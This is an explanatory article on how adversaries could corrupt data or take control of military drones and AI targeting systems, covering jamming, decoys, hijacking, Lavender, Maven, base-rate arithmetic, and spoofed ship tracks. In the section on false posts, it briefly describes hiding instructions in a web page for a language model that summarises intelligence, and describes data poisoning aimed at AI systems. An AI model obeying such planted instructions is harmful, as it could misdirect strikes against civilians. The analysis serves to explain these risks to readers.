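# Hacking of military autonomous systems: how adversaries could corrupt targeting data or take control of drone networks

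## What autonomous weapons and drone networks depend on

Military autonomous systems are weapons, vehicles and programs that carry out part of a military task, such as finding a route or recognising a tank, without a person directing each step. Hacking such a system means interfering with the data, signals or software it depends on. An adversary may try to make a drone crash, hit the wrong building or attack its own side by using a radio transmitter, a false photograph or a doctored software update.

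Governments were slow to treat autonomous weapons and cyber operations (attacks on or through computers) as one subject. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, described separate UN talks on each, with different officials and almost no contact between them. Campaigners and outside experts took part in the weapons talks, while the cyber talks were held in private. Yet Vignard pointed out that computer code is what makes weapons increasingly autonomous.

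### Four kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human action. This is close to the US Department of Defense's wording, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes as the model of the standard view. A weapon still counts if an operator is watching and could override it. It also doesn't need artificial intelligence. Landmines meet the definition, as do missile interceptors that armies have had for decades. In 2017, however, the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. A UN expert group has since agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that largely follows the American one but adds a reference to loss of life.

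In 2026, small, cheap drones began to select targets with a camera. On 6 July, a Russian Molniya, a light fixed-wing attack drone, killed three civilians during an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no person had picked the final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, gives their reasons: the drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of the half-dozen in that group was transmitting. Inside such drones, the investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but they are available there on resale markets, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. The investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where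 its software was to pick out something to hit, such as propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall before it could do so, and its remains killed the three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

This evidence comes from one side in a war. The Times reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed people, so the evidence is stronger for this type of drone than for that strike. Ukraine is testing similar software in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

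A test in Sweden shows more clearly how people and software can divide the choice of target. In January 2026 a small drone called ALMA, from the arms maker BAE Systems, flew over a snow-covered range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The strike drew wider attention only in September, through Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, whose full headline adds that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Amir's article, gives more detail on the human role. People defined the mission and set its limits, somebody pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by with an unbroken link to the aircraft but never took over. The drone therefore selected the vehicle within an area that people had drawn. The link was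 a precaution, since Scaleout, which wrote the software, describes the drone in *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* as able to work without continuous radio contact. Earlier weapons could also find their own targets. InternetUA mentions Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, which detects radar transmitters and attacks them.

A person flies a remotely piloted drone from a distance, usually by watching video from its camera. Both armies in Ukraine use them. Some now have limited automation, in which the operator chooses a target and software locks on to it for the last part of the flight. According to Meduza, this was the only large-scale use of machine vision before the new Russian drones appeared. Because a person still chooses the target, drones with this feature are not autonomous weapons.

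A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve, as Israel's Lavender did with suspected militants in Gaza. Related programs plan missions. According to the defence publisher Janes, Altra, a program from the arms company Helsing, is to draw up plans for groups of drones, which soldiers then prepare and launch. Altra also runs the ground stations from which an operator can load a mission on to a drone, take control of the drone and designate a target.

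A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their actions by exchanging data. The software company Auterion says that one operator sent three armed drones against three separate targets at the same time on 13 January 2026, at a US military range in Florida (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*). The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strike, while software navigated, kept the drones apart and guided them to their targets. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* points out that first-person-view drones need one pilot each for this work. Ukrainian soldiers have also used small swarms in combat. A person sets the target, and software on the drones determines which of them attacks first.

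Some groups of drones are not swarms in this sense. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo flights in which an operator marks an area on a map and a program calculates routes for the whole group. The drones fly there without GPS, and the operator takes manual control of each one in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month this way. The ministry mentions a single control interface but does not mention drones exchanging data with one another.

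### One strike from start to finish

In a hypothetical strike, an army is looking for enemy command posts along a river, and one seems to be in a sawmill.

1. Records and posts suggest a target. A villager has posted a photograph with military lorries in the background. Every night a dozen phones connect to the mast beside the sawmill, which the business register lists as closed. A decision-support system combines these facts and puts the sawmill near the top of its list. The inputs are the posts, the phone records and the government register, together with the past examples from which the software learned what a command post looks like.

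2. A person approves it. An officer opens the entry and finds a map, a score, the photograph and a few lines of explanation. The officer's input is this summary. The phone records themselves are somewhere else, and checking them would take hours.

3. The crew loads the mission. A ground computer turns the approval into a route, a search area around the sawmill and a type of vehicle to look for, and copies them to three drones. The inputs are the mission file and the software already on the drones, including a vision model (a program that has learned from example images to recognise objects) that arrived in an update last week.

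4. The first drone navigates there. Its inputs are satellite signals, its own motion sensors and stored pictures of the terrain, which it compares with the ground below. A control link, the connection that carries commands to a drone and video and status back, lets an operator call off the attack.

5. Its camera finds the target. The vision model labels a lorry in the yard as a command vehicle, the software ranks it above a tractor, and the drone steers towards it. The input is the stream of camera images.

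6. The other drones receive the sighting. The first drone sends them the type and position of the lorry, and they turn towards a yard that their own cameras have not yet covered. Their input is a message from another machine. It may travel over a mesh network, in which each radio can relay data for the others, as on some Russian drones. The ground station stores the sighting too, and next week the decision-support system will count it among its records.

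An output of one strike becomes an input to the next, so an error that enters at step 6 can return at step 1 and look like independent evidence.

Steps 5 and 6 involve some arithmetic, and Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains one way of doing it. The company tested the system at Karlskoga in Sweden, at −18 °C, on a different aircraft from ALMA and against different vehicles, so this may have been another flight. The vision model draws a box around an object in the image. To work out how far away the object is, the software uses the geometry of a simple camera:

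distance = focal length × real size of the object ÷ size of its image

The drone calculates its distance from a target by comparing the target's size in the camera image with its real size. The real size comes from stored data for each type of vehicle, so it depends on the label the model has just assigned. If the model mistakes a half-size dummy for a real launcher, the calculated distance will be twice the true one. The drone might still reach the dummy, since it keeps correcting its course using the live picture, but the position it passes to the other drones will be wrong.

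At 20 metres per second, the drone travels 60 centimetres in the 30 milliseconds the computer needs to process one image. Position estimates from single images were off by 0.5 to 5 per cent. The software reduced the error to one or two metres by averaging many estimates, giving more weight to high-confidence detections. It then ranks the objects by a weighted score. If the chosen object disappears behind a building, the drone flies to the object's last known position and looks again. The drone sends detections to the ground station and the other drones immediately if it has a radio link, and later if it doesn't.

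Scaleout describes this as flying without "GPS-assisted handholding", but lists GPS drift among the sources of error, which suggests that the calculation uses satellite positioning at some point. Claims that a drone is independent of outside signals are worth checking for such inputs, because a drone that uses a signal even slightly still depends on it to some degree.

### Secrecy, integrity and availability

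Computer security protects three properties of data and systems. Secrecy means that only authorised people can read the data. Availability means that people can use the data and the machines when they need them. Data integrity means that the data have not been falsified or altered without authority.

In the sawmill strike, a loss of secrecy lets the enemy learn that the sawmill is on the list and move out. A loss of availability leaves the officer with a blank screen or a drone in a ditch. After a loss of integrity, everything appears to work. The officer approves a plausible entry at the top of the list and the drone flies well, but the building it hits is full of families who fled there last month. Integrity matters most here because the other failures tend to be noticed before the strike or to prevent it, while a loss of integrity directs a fully working weapon at the wrong people. For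 a missile interceptor protecting a city, availability may well matter more. A loss of availability can also be dangerous in itself, since a drone that fails in the air falls with its explosives.

Ordinary engineering methods for reducing error give only partial protection against deliberate corruption. Averaging a hundred position estimates reduces independent random errors to about a tenth. But if an adversary has shifted every estimate by 50 metres in the same direction, the average is also off by 50 metres, and it looks more reliable than a single estimate because the estimates agree.

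Authentication is a cryptographic check that a message or program comes from an authorised sender. It can show that nobody changed a photograph after the camera took it, but not whether the lorries in the photograph are real or plywood decoys.

Secrecy still matters somewhat because losing it can help an adversary attack integrity. Ukrainian officials told the Times that the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted. According to Meduza, experts could therefore view the terrain images the drone could use to stay on course, and could read in its code what kinds of target it was trained to recognise. A defender who knows that a drone looks for propane tanks can hide real tanks and set up decoys.

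### Stopping, misleading and commanding

People use the word "hacked" for attacks that give an adversary very different degrees of power over a drone. The drone may fall out of the sky, hit a decoy or be flown by somebody else. People use the same word for all three because in each case an adversary has beaten the machine through technical skill, and because the owner often knows only that the drone did not do what it was meant to do.

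The usual way to stop a drone is jamming, which adds so much noise to a radio signal that the receiver cannot use it. Fortune (2025) reported that Russian jammers in Ukraine make drones veer off course or crash. The jammers' crews send the drones no orders and cannot choose where they come down, though an onlooker may think the enemy has taken control. Engineers can often modify a drone to work despite jamming. Many American drones failed at the front, but Shield AI's V-BAT, a surveillance drone, passed Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of changes in 2024.

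The enemy could mislead the sawmill drone by parking a plywood command vehicle in an empty yard nearby. The drone would attack the plywood even though its camera, computer and radio all worked as designed. Its owners may call this hacking because the enemy decided where the drone went, but nobody broke into the system. The adversary has to know what the system responds to and can trigger only the responses its designers built in, so a decoy that draws the drone to the yard could not send it back across the river to attack the officer's headquarters.

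Hijacking a weapon, or taking command of it, means making it carry out the adversary's orders, which is hacking in the everyday sense. To give a drone a new target in flight, the enemy must get a correctly formatted message to a receiver that accepts orders and pass whatever authentication the makers installed. The real operator must also fail to notice and reverse the order. A jamming signal only has to reach the receiver. A partly successful hijacking may only stop the drone, which is one reason hijacking is usually the hardest of the three kinds of attack. It is much easier if the makers left out authentication. It is also easier for an intruder inside a ground station like the one Janes describes, where loading missions and designating targets are normal functions and the orders come from an authorised computer.

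Misleading a drone can amount to controlling it, because an attacker who keeps feeding it false positions may be able to steer it without sending any commands. The makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone removed its radio, so there is no control link to jam or seize in flight. However, operators also cannot call the drone back, so they could not intervene after launch if someone had altered its mission file or vision model beforehand.

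## How social media and private records are used to choose targets

In the hypothetical strike, the army noticed the sawmill because of a villager's photograph, a dozen phones and an entry in a business register. Civilians and civilian offices made those records for reasons unrelated to the war. Armies now collect such records on whole populations and use software to search them for places and people to attack.

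Most of this software advises people and does not fire weapons. Israel's Lavender is a decision-support system, as is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. Armies and their critics disagree mainly about how much checking comes before a person approves a strike.

### What armies collect

In 2021 an Israeli officer published, under a pen name, a book that explains how to build a "target machine". *‘Lavender’* (2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the author was the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit. The book recommends giving the machine photographs, phone data, contact lists, social media connections and battlefield information. It also lists behaviour that should raise a person's rating, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing a phone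 every few months or moving house often.

Metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where, are usually enough to reveal these things without the text of any message. Encryption that hides the text may leave the metadata visible.

Governments and occupying armies also hold population registers, fingerprints and facial images. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) raises concerns about automated checkpoints, constant facial recognition and the biometric identity systems that some people must use to receive humanitarian aid. According to Ynetnews, three Israeli intelligence officials confirmed to The New York Times that the security services use facial recognition in Gaza.

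Companies hold much of the rest, including data brokers, which gather and sell personal data. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the data companies collect to place advertisements or answer search queries are also useful for surveillance. Location data that an app sells to advertisers, for instance, can show which phones spend the night at a barracks. A US executive order restricts sales of bulk personal data to "countries of concern", but Khlaaf and colleagues object that it does not cover AI models trained on the same data. Attackers can sometimes recover parts of a model's training data by querying it.

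An army can also use records that hackers have stolen. These may include material that was never for sale, such as a defence ministry's payroll.

### Matching records to one person

A phone company stores a number, a population register stores a name and address, and a drone video shows a face. Software has to establish that all three belong to the same person before it can combine them.

Clearview AI, an American company, has built a searchable collection of face pictures copied from social media. Its tool identifies people but does not direct weapons. Ukrainian authorities use it to link battlefield photographs to the profiles of Russian soldiers and other people, according to Privacy International, which calls such images a core component of wartime intelligence. A profile may add a name, a home town and a list of friends.

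Searching a very large photo collection for a soldier's face turns up lookalikes. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search through a billion photographs would return about a thousand wrong faces. The results might not include the soldier at all, since the soldier may never have posted a picture.

Unlike faces, phones change hands. One officer told +972 Magazine that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, because they lose them or give them to a friend or a wife. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., blamed most of Lavender's mistakes on these changes. B. said that a Hamas member would give his phone to his son, an older brother or a random man, and the army would then bomb that man in his house. The software also flagged people who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

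The army's systems could also link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family home. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked person arrived there. An error about who was carrying a phone could therefore lead to an attack, usually at night, on a house full of people. On several occasions the army struck a house when the intended target was not there, because nobody had checked just before the strike.

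### Scoring people and setting a threshold

The officers said the army trained the Lavender program on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they had in common. It then looked for those characteristics in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

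Lavender's scores depend on whom the army counts as a militant. A source who had worked with the program's data scientists said the training examples of militants included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A program trained on the phone records of rescue workers will tend to give other rescue workers high scores.

Someone must also choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". The list held 37,000 people at its peak, but its size changed as officers moved the threshold and widened or narrowed the definition of a Hamas operative.

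Some arithmetic shows how much the threshold matters. Take a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 people, of whom 1 per cent, or 10,000, are combatants. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) catches 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It flags 9,000 combatants and 49,500 other people, so the share of flagged people who are combatants is

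9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 49,500) ≈ 15 per cent.

The program correctly classifies 90 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of everyone else, but about 85 per cent of the people on its list are not combatants. Non-combatants outnumber combatants 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them puts many of them on the list. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The next table adds a stricter and a looser threshold, also with invented error rates.

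| Threshold | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Combatants as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 6,000 | 990 | 86% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Loose (catches 95%, wrongly flags 10%) | 9,500 | 99,000 | 9% |

Going from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 500 combatants and 49,500 other people. Only one in a hundred of the people added is a combatant, which is no better than picking people at random.

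Lavender's reported accuracy was much higher than 15 per cent. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had flagged and concluded that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. This figure is comparable to the last column of the table, not to the 90 per cent of combatants whom the imaginary classifier catches. If the result held for all 37,000 people Lavender listed as possible targets, about 3,700 of them had no such link, even though it had wrongly flagged only about one in 600 of the residents without links to Hamas.

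The real number of mistakes may well have been higher. Whenever officers lowered the threshold, they would have let in weaker cases than those in the sample. The staff who checked the sample may also have relied on the same phone records as the program, and so missed many of the phones that had changed hands. And a person could have a link to Hamas without belonging to its military wing, since Hamas also ran Gaza's government.

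### How much people check

The officers said that after the sample, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior militants, the only identity check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, listening to a voice or otherwise confirming the target's sex, and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

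This kind of check does remove some errors. If half of the 49,500 people wrongly flagged in the example were women, it would remove all of those women from the list. The list would then contain 24,750 men who are not combatants and 9,000 combatants, which raises the combatants' share from 15 to 27 per cent. The check would not remove a man who was wrongly flagged because he had been given his brother's phone.

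One officer spending 20 seconds on each person could check 37,000 people in about 206 hours. At an hour per person, a team of a hundred would need roughly nine working weeks. More careful checking was therefore possible, but it would have slowed the bombing, and B. said that superiors were shouting at his unit for more targets. Another officer defended the short checks, saying that junior militants did not justify the staff time.

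The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement printed in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. In a longer official account (IDF, 2024), updated in October 2026, the military says that an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must then weigh the expected harm to civilians before deciding whether to strike. It also says that a person's presence in Lavender can never be the only reason for an attack.

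Part of this disagreement may arise because the military describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. The officers also said that the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets by the time they spoke.

The two sides also disagree about what the software does, and there is some evidence on this besides the anonymous interviews. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that learned from lists of known militants and then rated other Palestinians by their similarity to them. +972 Magazine obtained a recording and the slides. The lecture seems inconsistent with the military's denial that it uses software to predict who is a terrorist, although the speaker stressed that people make the final decisions.

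*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges that outsiders can't settle the matter without access to the systems, but concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### Maven in 2026

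The US military's Project Maven began with computer vision, software that finds people and vehicles in drone video. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after protests over its role and the software company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now brings together data from drones, radar, satellites and written reports on one screen, according to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026). These sources suggest that Maven depends more on the military's own sensors and less on private records than Lavender does. A human officer reviews Maven's recommendations and either authorises a strike or passes the file up for further approval, according to Vision of Humanity.

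Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, Pentagon officials said at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a program of record, with a stable place in the budget, by the end of September. It has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Having everybody on one platform saves work, but a false entry can reach more people than it would have in one of the older systems.

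Officials credit Maven with helping American forces to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure does not show how carefully each target was checked, because many officers may have worked in parallel. A better indication is that, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The reduction may be harmless if people spent less time looking for information, but if they spent less time questioning it, the army has lost some of the protection that a human decision is meant to give.

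Maven now also includes commercial language models. The military connected it to Anthropic's Claude, which turned intelligence reports into plain language for officers. The US government ordered a phase-out of Anthropic's tools in March 2026, after the company refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Khlaaf and colleagues warned in 2024 that such models could become a link between commercial personal data and target lists, because developers train them on information about civilians. Much of their evidence was then proposals and sales pitches, including a defence contractor's offer to generate targeting reports automatically from public sources. Armies have since gone further, but using a model to summarise reports for an officer is still very different from selecting private individuals as targets based on what the model has memorised about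 them.

### Whether more data make targeting more accurate

Armies argue that they make fewer mistakes when they can compare more sources. The IDF says analysts need help to see everything relevant about a person before they decide, because Hamas has tens of thousands of members and hides among civilians. B. preferred the software because he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

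The mathematics supports the military argument if the sources are independent. Suppose the army in the base-rate example checks all 58,500 flagged people against a second source, which also flags 90 per cent of combatants and 5 per cent of others. The list shrinks to 8,100 combatants and 2,475 other people, and the combatants' share rises from 15 to 77 per cent.

But if the second source contains the same errors as the first, all 49,500 wrongly flagged people may stay on the list. A contact list, a location history and a WhatsApp group are not independent evidence if they all come from one phone, and that phone may now belong to somebody else. An enemy who falsified the phone's records would corrupt all three at once.

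Privacy International rejects the assumption that more data bring more accuracy. Large collections contain errors, biases and facts taken out of context, and the group argues that giving a targeting tool more data can multiply targets without making them more precise. Its example is Lavender, whose target list grew at least partly because officers lowered the threshold and widened the definition of a militant. The case is good evidence that such software makes it easy to produce more targets, but weaker evidence that the extra data made each judgement worse.

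American forces introduced Maven's computer vision in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the investigation published by The Intercept, reports that Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. However, President Trump had declared part of the country an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven's introduction, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. The figures don't support the claim that Maven reduced civilian harm, but they don't show that it caused the increase either.

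A strike in Syria shows how a correct detection can lead to a mistake. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that soldiers watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, known as Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed in error. By his account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody found out who was in it.

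Privacy International also objects to the mass surveillance that these systems require, even if their targeting is perfectly accurate. To find militants, software like Lavender has to compare them with everyone else in the population, so an army has to watch everyone. The group thinks this violates the right to privacy and discourages people from speaking, meeting and moving freely. Data protection laws often exempt defence and national security, as does the European Union's AI Act, so a person whose holiday photographs end up in a targeting database may have no legal way to object or even find out.

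Its briefing is mainly about autonomous weapons but also covers the decision-support systems that supply them with information. It recommends that governments restrict the data used in both, as part of a wider treaty. Under this proposal, armies should not reuse civilian data for targeting, especially data from social media or commercial companies, without "clear, lawful, and rights-respecting safeguards". An army could still use a soldier's public posts if the law allowed it and someone independent supervised the practice. Khlaaf and colleagues would go further with commercial AI models. They suggest removing personal data from the models' training data and keeping military systems entirely separate from the models.

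## How false posts and altered records could misdirect targeting

An enemy may have falsified some of the records that armies collect for targeting. An enemy who wanted the army in the hypothetical strike to bomb the sawmill could have faked the villager's photograph, paid people to leave their phones there overnight or changed the business register. If a language model summarised the evidence for the officer, the enemy could also have hidden an instruction to the model in a web page about the sawmill. Each method needs a different kind of access, and an army has to look in different places to catch them.

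### Publishing false posts, images and positions

Open-source intelligence comes from publicly available material, including social media. An enemy can corrupt it just by publishing something that an army's software will collect. A fake photograph of lorries at a sawmill could put the site on the target list or move it higher. An officer reviewing the target would see nothing unusual in the picture or the map. An analyst has the best chance of catching the fake before it reaches the officer, by comparing it with something its author doesn't control, such as a satellite image of the same sawmill.

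Krohley (2025) warns in *Anchoring Intelligence* that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do most of the work that convincing fakes used to require. One system can run thousands of invented accounts, each with its own posting history, and produce satellite images of military deployments that never happened. Krohley's evidence comes from Chinese influence campaigns, which try to change what people believe. Misdirecting targeting is harder, because an army can check a post against its own sensor data.

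A false post can affect a strike without persuading anyone. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for an Israeli security institute, that analysts may never see the planted material, only a search result, summary or recommendation from a program that has already used it.

Neither work names a case in which planted social media posts misdirected a strike. Hershkovitz describes four cases of manipulated data, including a Russian-linked network that placed false material where AI systems were likely to find it, but none involves a weapon. A real case would be the best evidence for both warnings, so its absence suggests that no well-known public one exists. This is only weak evidence that no such strike has happened, because armies rarely publish the intelligence behind a strike, and an army that was deceived might not find out.

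The nearest documented case involves warships. Ships use the automatic identification system (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio, which helps them avoid collisions. Receivers on shore pass the broadcasts to public websites. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how analysts first noticed sailing boats hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic whose signals had supposedly been received by land antennas with a range of about 60 miles. The boats belonged to a simulated race. Its organisers had fed invented positions into a public AIS site, which passed them on to other data providers.

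In February 2021, position messages showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres in the Baltic. The Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. The analyst Bjorn Bergman found an unusual pattern in the false messages and searched a global database for it. He found matching tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

Bergman compared the tracks of 15 of these ships with satellite images taken at the same time, and none of the ships was where its track put it. When the same ships were broadcasting normally, the images always showed a vessel at the broadcast position. This is strong evidence that the 15 tracks were false. The other tracks are suspect because they share the pattern, but many had no satellite image to check them against.

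One false track showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing from Odesa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol on 18 and 19 June 2021. The ship was in port in Odesa, visible to witnesses and on a live webcam. Four days later it did sail past Crimea, and Russian forces claimed to have fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. Bergman does not know who made the false tracks or how they entered the data, and does not link them to any attack.

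Some people search public data for military targets. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an Iran-linked user who was using Claude to build a program that tracks American naval forces from public information, including ship transponder identifiers (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Unless its builders added a check for false data, such a program would treat an invented destroyer as real.

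### How much three reports prove

Three reports about the sawmill may make an army much more confident than one would, but whether that added confidence is justified depends on where the reports came from.

Suppose that 1 per cent of sites like the sawmill are military, so the odds are 1 to 99. Each report is ten times likelier to appear if the site is military than if it is civilian. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by ten for each independent report:

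(1 ÷ 99) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ÷ 99

Odds of 1,000 to 99 mean a probability of 1,000 ÷ 1,099, or about 91 per cent.

If the second and third reports were copied from the first, the army has only one piece of evidence. The odds become 10 to 99, or about 9 per cent. If an enemy would have posted all three reports whether or not the site was military, they carry no information and the probability stays at 1 per cent. If the enemy posts mainly about harmless buildings, to draw missiles away from its own bases, each report slightly lowers the probability that the site is military.

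Analysts usually won't know which of these situations they are in, but even a small suspicion of deception makes a large difference. Suppose each genuine report appears half the time for a military site and one time in twenty for a civilian site, which keeps the ratio at ten. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that an enemy has planted all three reports, whatever the type of site, the probability that the site is military drops from 91 to 12 per cent. Three genuine but mistaken reports would occur for only one in 8,000 civilian sites, so if the site is civilian, deception is a much more likely explanation for the reports.

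| Where the three reports came from | Chance that the site is military |
|---|---|
| Three independent observers | 91% |
| Probably independent observers, with a 1-in-1,000 chance that an enemy planted all three | 53% |
| Probably independent observers, with a 1-in-100 chance that an enemy planted all three | 12% |
| One observer, whom two others copied | 9% |
| An enemy who would have posted them either way | 1% |

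The US military has had trouble ensuring that its sources of intelligence are independent. A former drone operator for its Joint Special Operations Command told The Intercept (2014) that a strike in Yemen or Somalia needed at least two sources, but that both often involved data from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. In Yemen, the command typically located a phone and then watched the place with a drone's camera, which could confirm that somebody was there. If the wanted man had given his phone away, the phone signal and the video would still match but would lead to the wrong person.

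A spokeswoman for the National Security Council replied that the government never relied on a single piece of information and used a variety of sources and methods. Even if that is true, the operator's objection could still hold, because several methods can all rely on the same phone.

### Changing how real people and devices appear

People can also mislead an army without breaking into anything, by changing what their own devices report. The resulting records are genuine. For example, a phone's location record can correctly show that it was in a house when somebody other than its owner was carrying it.

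The former operator said that some Taliban leaders knew the NSA was tracking their phones, so at meetings they put all their SIM cards in a bag and everybody left with a different one. Some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards linked to their names in the American system. Brandon Bryant, who operated the cameras and sensors on US Air Force drones, also described targets who threw away SIM cards or moved them to new phones.

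The equipment on the drones could locate a phone to within about 30 feet, but could not identify who was holding it. The Taliban leaders swapped SIM cards to hide, and The Intercept does not report that they chose who would die in their place. A strike on a leader's card could still have killed whichever fighter drew it from the bag. Other targets, unaware of the tracking, lent their phones to friends, children and wives. The operator said the programme had "absolutely" killed innocent people, though he did not connect any particular death to a swapped card.

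An enemy could corrupt a target list by deliberately giving a tracked phone to an unsuspecting person. The more the list depended on phones, the more errors this would cause. Officers who used the Lavender targeting program described similar mistakes when phones changed hands innocently, so such a program would also be vulnerable to deliberate swaps.

Ships can also falsify their own positions. In February 2023, four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away, according to Global Fishing Watch. In the case of the warships, somebody else had apparently invented the broadcasts.

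A military could also change its own routine to mislead enemy software. In a 2020 essay for The Forge, an Australian defence website, Jacob Simpson proposed using this tactic against programs that combine many kinds of intelligence and warn of unusual activity. If the software flags a sudden rise in transport flights as a sign of an attack, an air force that knows how many flights trigger the warning can stay below that number. It can also make unusual behaviour look normal by introducing it slowly.

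Suppose the software has recently recorded an average of 20 flights a day and raises an alert at ten above that average. An air force that adds one daily flight each week will reach 40 a day after 20 weeks, and may never trigger the alert because the average rises too. The method depends on good intelligence about the software and on the software learning from what it observes. This second condition makes the method similar to poisoning training data. Simpson was writing about future systems and reported no test.

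Access logs and checks for doctored files won't catch any of this, because nobody has broken into the system or altered a file. Somebody has to compare the device with the person or ship it is supposed to represent, for example by listening to a voice on the phone, looking at a face or finding the ship on a satellite image. To detect slow changes in routine, analysts can compare this month with the same month a year ago instead of with last week.

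### Altering or deleting records

An enemy needs an account with editing permission, a software flaw or a disloyal employee to change an army's own records. This is harder than publishing a false post, but an altered record carries more authority because people expect social media posts to need checking, while an entry in an official target database may already have passed its checks.

A small change to a record can misdirect targeting. Altering a latitude by a thousandth of a degree moves a target by about 111 metres. An intruder could also relabel a clinic as a barracks, change the date on an old photograph or delete a school from a list of protected places. Deletions may be the hardest to notice, because an officer who looks at the target sees no sign that a warning is missing.

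On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike was an error that nobody has attributed to hacking, but it shows how a wrong record can pass through many people uncorrected. In the Guardian article *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Baker (2026) traces the strike to a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still classified the building as a military facility. Officers at US Central Command used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates, according to a New York Times report quoted by FlowingData.

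*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation of the school, which had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. The investigation found that workers had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances dividing the two by 2017. By 2018, a satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

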